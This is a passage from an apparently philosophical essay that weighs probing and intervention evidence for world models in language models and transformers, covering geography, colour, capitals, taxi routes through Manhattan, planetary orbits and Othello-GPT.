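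To test this, they trained probes on data that left out a whole country, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. They measured the proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it didn't. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. When they left out one borough of New York City at a time, the error for the city rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not much better than chance.

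Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned a layout of its own, which the probe has to convert into degrees. They accept that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that cross borders, such as "Mediterranean" or "tropical". Dates did much better in this test. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

This is good evidence that the model stores more than a bare list of countries. It doesn't show that the model uses the layout of places rather than the statistics of their names. Portuguese cities probably appear in text with Spanish cities more often than with Japanese ones, so a model that had learned only which names appear together would also put Portugal near Spain.

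Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses this information. They found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One of these, in the 7-billion-weight model, tracked release dates. They gave that model prompts that named a song, a film or a book and ended with "was written in 19". Fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

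Setting one "space neuron" to 0 made the model much worse at predicting "Europe" as the next word after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes. The loss rose by 1.97, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its previous value. For another space neuron, the worst-affected predictions were mostly climate codes for particular towns. Climate depends on latitude, so a sense of location would probably help to predict these codes. But these examples come from lists of only the ten worst-affected predictions for each neuron, which don't show how often the neurons matter. A neuron that tracked which words writers use about a region would also help to predict climate codes.

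### Maps from word counts

Long before large language models existed, researchers knew that text contains information about where places are. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reviews this work. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from patterns of word use. Others later predicted coordinates, population and GDP from the static embeddings produced by Word2Vec. This method learns a single vector for each word from the words that occur near it, and the vector is the same in every sentence.

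Word vectors can reflect geography because writers mention Lyon with Grenoble more often than with Osaka, which makes the vectors for nearby cities similar. Louwerse and Benesh (2012) recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth is fictional, so that map can only have come from the way Tolkien wrote about it.

Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this research but thought it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had used 3,527 cities, and according to *World Properties without World Models*, it found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec. The three language models were much smaller than Llama-2, so a larger model might still do better than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test both on the same names, which would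 be needed to find out.

*World Properties without World Models* reruns published analyses with static embeddings in place of a language model's activations, to measure how much of the supposed evidence for a representation was already present in relations between words. Three of the analyses use the original test items, and a fourth applies a matching procedure to new items.

This control is necessary because if a static embedding scores 0.8 and a language model scores 0.9, only the difference could be evidence of something that such simple word statistics don't provide. Even that difference could come from more complex word statistics, since a language model takes account of word order and long contexts. Equal scores wouldn't settle the matter either, because a network might contain the same information as Word2Vec and use it quite differently.

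### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a colour space whose three dimensions run from dark to light, red to green and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space matches how different they look to people.

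For each sample, Abdou and colleagues averaged a language model's activations for the words people had used, then trained a linear probe to predict the sample's position in CIELAB. They did the same with two kinds of simple word statistics. One was fastText, a static embedding. The other was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

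PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Suppose "red" is one word in 1,000 and "wine" one in 10,000. By chance they would be neighbours once in 10 million words. If they are actually neighbours once in a million words, which is 10 times as often, their PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. A colour word's list of PMI values, one for each word in the vocabulary, summarises which words appear next to it more or less often than they would by chance.

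The table gives the share of variation in colour that each probe explained, minus its score when the colours were shuffled. It also gives a rank correlation for the 18 most common colour words, which measures how well similarity between the words' vectors matches similarity between the colours. For the language models, the scores are from the best layers when the words were in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red".

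| Source of the vectors | Linear probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| fastText | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| ELECTRA | 0.78 | 0.23 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that the language models encode the structure of colour markedly better than simple statistics do, but this seems to overstate the difference. The probe scores for BERT and ELECTRA are only 0.04 and 0.06 above fastText's, and the rank correlations are practically the same.

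The fit also varied with how people use the words. Colour words that occur mostly in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched the colours less well than words with more varied grammatical uses. This suggests that the match comes from word statistics. It doesn't show what the model's internal state is supposed to track, because a state that was supposed to track colour itself would also be less accurate where the text gave poor evidence about colour.

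The study has no interventions, so it shows a correspondence but doesn't test whether the model uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites research on colour and direction to show that language models meet the conditions of structural theories of representation. The colour research shows this only if a structural theory doesn't require the system to use the correspondence.

### From a country to its capital

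The best evidence that a model uses a relation between vectors is an experiment on capitals, in which the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found this vector in GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers. After each layer, they applied the model's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to see which word was most probable. When the question was about the capital of Poland, the most probable word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19, where the feed-forward network added the vector.

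They then tested whether this vector would work when nothing in the prompt suggested capitals. They gave the model nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated several times, which made "China" the likely next word. In layers 18 to 23, they replaced the output of the feed-forward networks with the vector from the Polish question. Across all countries, the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place on average, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases for countries and 20% for American states. Occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

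Merullo and colleagues suspect that the failures occur with countries that seldom appear in the training text. Another model, GPT-J, gave weaker results for capitals. Even so, the later layers seem to respond to a fairly consistent offset between countries and their capitals, and a probe could not have shown this response.

However, the relation between a country and its capital isn't a relation in space, and static embeddings contain the same kind of offset. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), an early paper on such vectors, gives the example:

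Paris − France + Italy = Rome

Merullo and colleagues note that language models also resemble static embeddings in their failures. Static embeddings handle relations poorly when the relations aren't one-to-one, such as the relation between a country and its official language, and the language models did not seem to use the vector mechanism for these either. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tested pairs such as Athens and Greece in a language model. For capitals of well-known countries, the arithmetic was slightly more accurate when the model received each word alone than when the word followed "She travelled to", so the offset doesn't depend on a sentence about travel or geography. These results make it plausible that the model relies on a pattern in how people use the words, though the pattern exists because countries have capitals.

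### Moving cities on the map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with under 2 billion weights. They then changed the activations by gradient descent, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT, to move the probes' predictions closer to the true coordinates or further from them.

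Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the activations in earlier layers closer to the city's true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes made no difference. When the researchers moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. This shows that the edit affected later layers in a geographically sensible way. But the classifier isn't part of GPT-Neo, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-Neo itself uses location to name a country.

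They therefore also tested GPT-Neo's own next-word predictions on prompts of the form "... is located in the country of". Taking eighty steps away from the true coordinates reduced its accuracy by about 0.50, to nearly zero, while taking eighty steps towards them raised it by only 0.0018.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the model was already close to the best it could do. This is hard to accept, because a fall of 0.50, to nearly zero, means that the model had been wrong about half the time. If wrong locations were causing those mistakes, correcting the locations should have fixed more of them. Perhaps the model placed most cities roughly correctly and failed for some other reason, such as not retrieving the country's name.

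The large fall may not be specific to geography. Eighty steps that each increase the probe's error may produce activations unlike any the model normally has, and the later layers might then fail at almost anything. Chen and colleagues report a comparison with random changes for the classifier but not for the next-word test. They also don't check whether the edits worsen predictions unrelated to geography, though they propose this for future work.

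The prompts make the task easier than it looks. Chen and colleagues added the administrative district to tell cities with the same name apart, as in "London, Ontario". A model could name the country from "Ontario" without representing the city's location. Gurnee and Tegmark took more care, rewriting "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the token they probed wouldn't be the name of a state.

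### Changing one match without the other

Even a flawless version of this experiment would leave the original question open. If moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires on the map also makes its vector more like those of the words that usually occur with "Buenos Aires", the edit has changed the fit to both the real geography and the word statistics. Williams proposes changing them separately. The experimenter adjusts a layer's geometry to fit the real structure more closely, then starts again from the original layer and adjusts it to fit the word statistics more closely. If the model exploits the real structure, the first adjustment should improve performance more than the second at some layer. Weakening the fit to the real structure should also harm performance more than weakening the fit to the word statistics.

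This requires cases where the two structures differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". The experimenter could therefore adjust one copy of the model's activations so that the step from Australia and Nigeria leads to Canberra and Abuja, and another copy so that the same step leads to Sydney and Lagos. For locations, she could use pairs such as London and New York, which writers probably mention together far more often than one would expect for cities more than 5,000 kilometres apart.

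The two adjustments would have to be the same size, since a larger change is more likely to do damage. A sensible test would include random changes of that size and check that the new activations resemble ordinary ones. Adjusting many countries together would also be important, because a result for Australia alone would show which city the model connects with Australia, but not whether the model relies on a pattern of relations.

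### Why the measure of success matters

Williams insists that the measure of success must match the way the model was trained. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that after "the capital of Australia is", careless writers put "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%, while encyclopaedias put "Sydney" 2% of the time and "Canberra" 98%. One adjustment to the model makes it give "Sydney" a probability of 0.2 and "Canberra" 0.8, and another swaps these probabilities.

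| Adjustment | Probability of the true answer | Average loss, careless writers | Average loss, encyclopaedias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards real capitals | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Towards word statistics | 0.2 | 0.78 | 1.58 |

The adjustment towards real capitals always does better if success means giving the true answer, but if success means predicting the next token, the better adjustment depends on the text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, so for a purely pretrained model Williams would measure success by the average loss over all the text the model makes predictions on. For a chatbot fine-tuned on human preferences, he would count true and appropriate answers instead.

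All the language models in the studies of places, dates, colours and capitals were pretrained without human feedback, but Chen and colleagues scored GPT-Neo by whether it named the right country. This probably made little difference in their experiment, because text about Paris nearly always puts it in France, but it would matter for Sydney and Lagos. They also adjusted only the fit to real coordinates, so they ran at most half of Williams's test. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Merullo and colleagues varied the two correspondences separately.

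The Australian example shows a further difficulty with the test. "Sydney" may be the city that occurs most often with "Australia", but "Canberra" is probably the word that most often follows "the capital of Australia is". If the adjustment towards Canberra worked better, this would show that the model relies on something better than simple co-occurrence. It wouldn't show that the model relies on the capitals themselves, because a richer statistic of the text, such as which word most often follows that phrase, gives the same answers.

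The most informative version would compare layers. Williams imagines a pretrained model that starts from the real capitals and then changes its answer if the prompt seems to be written by someone who knows little geography. In such a model, adjusting towards the real capitals should help more at an early layer, and adjusting towards what this writer would put should help more at a late one. A model without that intermediate step shouldn't show this reversal, so finding it would be good evidence that the model separates which city is the capital from the mistakes a writer is likely to make. However, the early state might still only track what well-informed writers put, since they are nearly always right about capitals.

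## Defining a world model, and telling a wrong one from none

People who argue about whether a network has a world model often mean different things by the term. Li and colleagues, who denied that a table of tic-tac-toe positions is a model of the game, gave the term a mathematical definition after seeing heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what anyone was arguing about.

### Two routes from the world to the model

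One of their examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. In 2017 they reported that a single neuron in it showed whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased. The definition needs five spaces:

| Space | What it contains | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| W | States of the world | Reviewers and their feelings |
| X | Input data | The text of a review |
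| Z | Internal states at some layer | Activations |
| Y | Outputs | The next character |
| M | States of the model | The reviewer's sentiment |

Five maps connect them:

α: W → X (people write reviews, and someone collects them)

f₁: X → Z (the earlier layers)

f₂: Z → Y (the later layers)

g: Z → M (a probe, which here just reads the one neuron)

φ₁: W → M (a person labels the reviewer's sentiment)

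The internal states contain the world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where ∘ means applying the map on the right first. There are two ways to get from the world to a sentiment. A person can label it, or the reviewer can write the review, the network process it and the probe read the neuron. Mathematicians say that the diagram of these maps commutes if both routes always lead to the same place. Real networks rarely meet the equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

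The investigator has to limit g and φ₁ to simple functions in advance. Otherwise she could choose any g and define φ₁ as whatever makes the equation true. "Simple" might mean linear for g, and for φ₁ it often means something a person can describe and label, though Li and colleagues admit that this is vague.

Three further conditions exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple map leads straight from the input to M. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of one variable in a system of n variables contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A network that receives a long series of readings might therefore seem to have discovered hidden variables that were already in its input. Word counts already contain a rough linear map of places, so Li and colleagues want more work before anyone calls the map in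 Llama-2 learned.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple map recovers M from the network's output. If a network's task is to report sentiment, we would expect to find sentiment in the layer before the output, so finding it there doesn't show an emergent world model.

It is *causal* if the later layers depend on it. In the strongest case, M determines the whole output:

φ₂ ∘ g = f₂

for some map φ₂ from M to Y. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a complete model inside a chatbot. A weaker condition concerns only some aspect A of the output, which a map h extracts:

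h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

Here φ₂ leads from M to A, and A must vary between inputs. The review neuron meets this condition. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters fixed the neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1. But the neuron doesn't determine which character comes next.

A *local* world model satisfies these equations only for a subset W′ of the world's states. In one example, researchers tuned a language model on descriptions of actions in a small artificial domain and found that its activations tracked the results of those actions. They had no evidence that the same structure did anything when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

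The investigator chooses W, M and φ₁, so she also chooses what the network's states have to match. Suppose a sarcastic reviewer writes "Wonderful, it broke on the first day", and the neuron indicates a pleased reviewer. The two routes disagree if φ₁ is the reviewer's actual feeling, but agree if φ₁ is whether the words sound favourable. Both functions are simple, and nothing in the diagram favours either.

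The definition also doesn't allow for a mistaken world model. In Cummins's terms, φ₁ gives the state of the target, g gives the content, and the equation requires them to agree. A disagreement makes the network a worse candidate for having a model of the reviewer's feelings at all, rather than making M a wrong model of them.

### Preserving the structure of the real world

A definition from cognitive science is more demanding in some ways. In the published version of their article, which Williams quotes, Yildirim and Paul define world models as representations that preserve the structure of real things, relations and processes and affect behaviour. In the 2023 preprint, *From task structures to world models*, they describe world models as causal abstractions, such as a person's sense of how objects move when pushed.

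Li and colleagues require only a state that matches the current state of the world, and deliberately leave out the ability to predict what an action would do. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, explains the difference with examples from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen to the earth's orbit if the sun were 5% heavier. Li and colleagues' definition covers things like the map, while Yildirim and Paul mean something closer to the simulator.

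Mitchell adds that all of these are tools for a user, and that nobody understands well what the user is when the model is inside a brain or a machine. Millikan's concept of a consumer was an attempt to identify that user.

Yildirim and Paul's definition contains the word "representations", so it can't explain what makes an internal state represent anything. It also takes for granted which part of the world the state models. And because it requires a world model to preserve structure, a network that got the structure badly wrong would not count as having a world model.

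An example from Yildirim and Paul shows why it can be reasonable to conclude that a network lacks a world model. In 2023 they asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and each time it correctly chose the ball on the box. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", eight of the ten answers said the cube on the sphere was easier. They suggest that the network may have compared how plausible the phrases were. A mistaken theory of balance would explain the wrong answers, but not why rewording the same question changed most of the answers.

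### Histories with the same future

Computer scientists have an exact criterion for when two descriptions should be treated the same. A ticket gate that lets someone through after exactly two coins can illustrate it. The gate's record is a sequence of "coin", "pass" and "wait" events. "Coin" is allowed only when the gate holds fewer than two coins. "Pass" is allowed only when it holds two, and empties it. "Wait" is always allowed and changes nothing. The gate is a finite automaton, which means it has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. It has three states, for zero, one and two coins.

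The records "coin", "wait, coin" and "coin, coin, pass, coin" all leave one coin in the gate, so exactly the same sequences can follow each of them. Such histories are predictively equivalent:

s₁ ~ s₂ if and only if, for every continuation x, s₁x is allowed exactly when s₂x is allowed

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, shows that the smallest automaton for a set of sequences has one state for each group of equivalent histories. So we can find the gate's states without looking inside it or even knowing that it uses coins.

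Looking only one item ahead gives too few groups:

| History | Coins held | Allowed next | Can "coin, pass" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | coin, wait | No |
| wait, coin | 1 | coin, wait | Yes |
| wait, coin, coin | 2 | wait, pass | No |

The states "zero coins" and "one coin" allow the same next items, so only a continuation of two or more items, such as "coin, pass", can distinguish them. Grouping states by their allowed next items is therefore coarser than grouping them by all their allowed continuations, and gives two groups instead of three.

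This matters because researchers often test a network by checking whether its most probable next item is legal. A program that always predicted "wait" would get a perfect score on the gate. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a less obvious case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 would make legal predictions for more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

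They also prove that if a network identifies exactly which next items are legal after every history, it gets all longer futures right too, because any future is a series of single steps. But a network that is nearly perfect on single steps may not be nearly perfect on longer futures, as the disc example shows.

Even perfect prediction doesn't require an internal state for each group. A transformer can consult the whole history at every step, so it could check whether two coins have arrived since the last "pass". Its activations at the latest item might have one pattern for "yes" and another for "no", and a probe would find no difference between zero coins and one. This network has recovered the gate completely by Vafa and colleagues' behavioural standard, but it has no model of the number of coins in those activations by Li and colleagues' standard.

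Under predictive equivalence, it doesn't matter whether an investigator calls a square "black" or "mine", as long as she groups the same histories together. But she still has to supply the automaton, and many different things can share the same automaton. An office that releases a document after two signatures has the same three states as the gate, so a network's grouping of histories can't show whether it is about the office or the gate.

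### The taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues applied these ideas to a real place by training transformers on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of actual taxi rides and computed routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers were not given the map, and each training sequence contained only the origin, the destination and then a list of compass directions, such as north or south-east.

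The first training set contained the shortest routes. The second contained "noisy" shortest routes, computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks through the city. For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest.

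The networks also passed the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost every time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues then introduced two measures that test longer continuations. For *sequence compression*, they took two histories that lead to the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. They counted a direction as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 0.01. For *sequence distinction*, they took histories that lead to different states and looked for the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other, such as "coin, pass" in the gate example. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allowed only after the correct history. Precision is the share of the distinctions the network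 made that were correct.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true street map would score 1 on each measure. For the network trained on random walks, compression was perfect when Vafa and colleagues tested equivalence only one turn ahead, but 0.50 when they tested it over complete continuations.

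Compression is a severe test because a single turn can cause a failure. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one history and counted a failure if any turn in them fell below the probability threshold after the other history. A network could fail because it gave one unlikely turn a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other. Although they also tried other thresholds and other ways of deciding which turns a network allows, a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the network represented the wrong location half the time.

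They also tried to draw the city map that the networks' routes implied. A program placed every intersection at its real location and followed 6,400 routes generated by a network. If a turn matched a real street, the program drew that street. Otherwise, it added a street in the required direction, choosing the one that would make the most of the remaining route work. It limited the length of added streets and the number that could meet at an intersection.

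The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and randomly changed directions until the routes had errors as often as the network's did. The map made from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random departures from a correct map.

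To create detours, the experimenters intervened at each turn with a fixed probability, replacing the network's choice with another legal turn picked at random and letting it continue from there. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
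| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa as describing the 1% case as closing 1% of the streets, but the experiment diverted the car and left the streets open. The shortest routes in the training set average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1% per turn, no more than about a third of routes should include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so one detour seems to have been enough to make almost any route invalid.

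The random-walk network handled detours very well, even though the map reconstructed from its routes was the one with the impossible streets. Its training had included cars in all sorts of bad positions for reaching their destinations, while the routes used to train the shortest-route network contained no wrong turns. A network can therefore navigate quite reliably even if the map reconstructed from its routes is strange.

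Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between ability and coherence in language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further clues the same way for only 21% of the pairs.

### Testing a network by teaching it something new

The Manhattan measures apply to a trained network doing its usual task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what such a network can easily learn next. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others when it generalises. This preference is its inductive bias. If a network has organised its input by the states of some world, it should readily learn new rules that depend on those states.

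Their inductive-bias probe works like this for a world with finitely many states. The experimenters give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories and record its predictions for other histories. Then they start again from the original network with new labels, and do this 100 times in all. Two numbers summarise the results:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

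D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB and D-IB are both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. R-IB measures whether the network treats histories as alike when they lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it keeps different states apart. A network that always predicted 0 would score perfectly on R-IB and terribly on D-IB.

Suppose the random labels for the ticket gate are 0 for no coins and 1 for one coin. A network that has learned from "wait" and "coin, wait" should predict 0 for "coin, coin, pass". This rule would be hard to learn for a network that organises its histories only by what may come next, because the rule separates zero coins from one.

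Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in a world where a marker moves left and right along five positions. The three middle positions allow the same moves. A transformer's top predictions were always legal, but its R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB was 0.68. It separated positions less well when they allowed the same moves (0.63) than when they didn't (0.71). The difference is small, but all five kinds of network they tested showed it. Their results for Othello were also weak.

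### Planets without gravity

Their best-known experiment concerns orbits. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why, with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other things:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

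They then applied a version of the probe for continuous states, in which the new rules were simple functions of a planet's mass, relative position and relative velocity. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three didn't include distance. The same program found Newton's law in all five samples when it received predictions from a simple method with access to the true masses and positions.

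The comparison shows that the network's predictions were too poor to reveal the law, and that better predictions would have revealed it. It doesn't show that the network computes these formulas, because a search that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials will find some formula for almost any set of poor predictions.

The training data also contained little evidence about a planet's mass, which hardly affects its own orbit but does affect the force on it. Two histories could be nearly equivalent for predicting positions but involve quite different forces. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two of the true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. After that, only the distance varied within a system, and the network still didn't learn correctly how force depends on distance.

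In a smaller test, three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without being told that it was a force. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The models had certainly encountered Newton's law in text, so their failure was in applying it to unlabelled numbers rather than in learning it.

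### Kepler's network and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Neighbouring intervals began training with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn which ones were close together, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined its vectors with a linear probe, the fit to the true coordinates was 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to compute a force that depends on them.

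Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the training inputs so small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions the result was reversed, and R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately.

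The evidence for the Newtonian network is weaker than these scores suggest. Over a short time step, the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one is nearly proportional to the force. If a network encodes those three positions linearly, a linear probe can find the force even if the network never calculated it to make its prediction. Interventions could show whether it did, but Liu and colleagues relied on probes.

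Their result still affects how one should read the earlier experiment. A researcher who tested the 100-position network only for forces would have got a fairly good but imperfect score, and might have concluded that it had a rough model of Newton's mechanics. The network would have seemed inaccurate because she was comparing it with Newton's mechanics, when it had an excellent model of ellipses. Every orbit in the training data was an ellipse around a sun, so nothing in the training favoured Newton's description over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their probe can only test for a world model specified in advance.

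### A bad map of Manhattan, or no map of it

Commentators have described the taxi networks in two ways. In the account from MIT, the recovered maps looked like "an imagined New York City", which suggests that the networks have an incorrect model of the city. Quanta Magazine describes a large collection of rules of thumb with no coherent map behind them, which suggests that the networks have no model of the city at all.

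Inaccuracy alone can't show whether a network has a wrong world model or none. In *muddles about models*, Marcus objects that Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic, and concludes that such correlations are no substitute for a map. But many seventeenth-century maps showed California as an island. They were still maps of America, though bad ones, because their makers were trying to map America and their buyers used them for that purpose. A network can make errors just as large without any comparable intention or use that would make its representation about America, or Manhattan.

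The impossible streets depend on the assumption that the network was supposed to match Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues' program placed each intersection at its real Manhattan location before drawing the streets. A street labelled north-west runs east only if its two ends are in those places. Without the real locations, the network's routes imply a set of labelled connections, and some other city, perhaps with flyovers, might fit many of them. Fixing the locations made sense for comparing the result with Manhattan, but it means the picture can't be evidence for the assumption.

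Whether the network has anything that works like a map is a separate question from whether that map is supposed to fit Manhattan. In the ticket gate example, suppose a network allows "pass" only after three coins. Its predictions sort histories into four groups, so it has a consistent model of a gate. That model is wrong if its target is the two-coin gate, but perfect if its target is a three-coin gate in the next station. Another network might allow "pass" after two coins if the record began with "wait", after five if it didn't, and at random after long records. It would also make mistakes about the two-coin gate, but unlike the first network, it would not describe any gate.

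A network with a false but consistent map of Manhattan would repeat its mistakes. If the map included a street that doesn't exist, the network should use that street on the way to many destinations, no matter how the car reached the corner, and its later turns should make sense from where the street ended. An intervention that removed the street should improve all the routes that used it. If the network had only rules of thumb, the street would appear on some routes and not others, and each mistake would need its own correction.

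The low compression scores show that the network treated arrivals at the same corner differently, which could result from rules of thumb or from a false map. Vafa and colleagues used the real map to decide which histories arrive at the same corner. On a false map, "north, east" and "east, north" might lead to different places, so a network that followed it would fail the test. Their comparison with randomly altered routes rules out the correct map with occasional slips, but not an incorrect map that the network uses consistently.

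A more informative comparison would start from an incorrect map. One could move a few hundred streets, generate routes from the altered city, and see how a model that follows that map perfectly scores on compression and what the reconstruction looks like. One could also group histories by the futures the network allows, without using the real streets. As many as 21 million stable groups would be reasonable, since each combination of intersection and destination can be a state. If almost every history had its own group, the network would have no map in this sense.

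On present evidence, the two extreme networks probably deserve different descriptions. The one trained on shortest routes distinguishes places badly, and a single detour usually defeats it, so it is hard to tell whether it has a map or only a set of directions. The random-walk network distinguishes nearly all the states it should, its probe finds the right intersection 99% of the time, and it can recover from repeated detours. This suggests that it tracks the car's location, but in a partly inconsistent way.

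Whether the network's inconsistencies are errors about Manhattan depends on facts outside these tests. If training history determines what a network represents, there is a reason to count Manhattan's streets as its target, because all its training routes came from them. A taxi company that followed the network's directions would also give it that target. But training scored the network only on the listed directions, which Vafa and colleagues computed from a digital map. If that map had omitted a real street, training would have penalised the network for including it. On a strict reading of the training history, the network would be correct to omit the street, though a driver looking for it would call the omission a mistake.

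## What Othello-GPT represents

The activations in Othello-GPT could be about the moves so far, the position those moves produced, or the legal next moves. They could also be about many local facts, such as that a move on a certain square would enclose discs along a certain diagonal. Probes and edits seem to favour the position, but in an ordinary game all of these change together, because the moves determine the position, which determines the local facts, which determine the legal moves. To choose between them, we need games where one changes and another stays the same.

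### Games that separate the candidates

Othello-GPT's games start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with either C5 or D6, the disc on D5 turns black, and white can reply with C4, C6 or E6. But the positions differ, because black's new disc is on C5 in one and D6 in the other. A state that represented the position would therefore differ between the two openings, unlike a state that represented only the legal next moves.

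Different sequences of moves in Othello can lead to the same position, as C5 E6 F3 E3 F4 and C5 E6 F4 E3 F3 do. An internal state that represented only the position would be the same after both, while one that recorded all the moves in order would differ.

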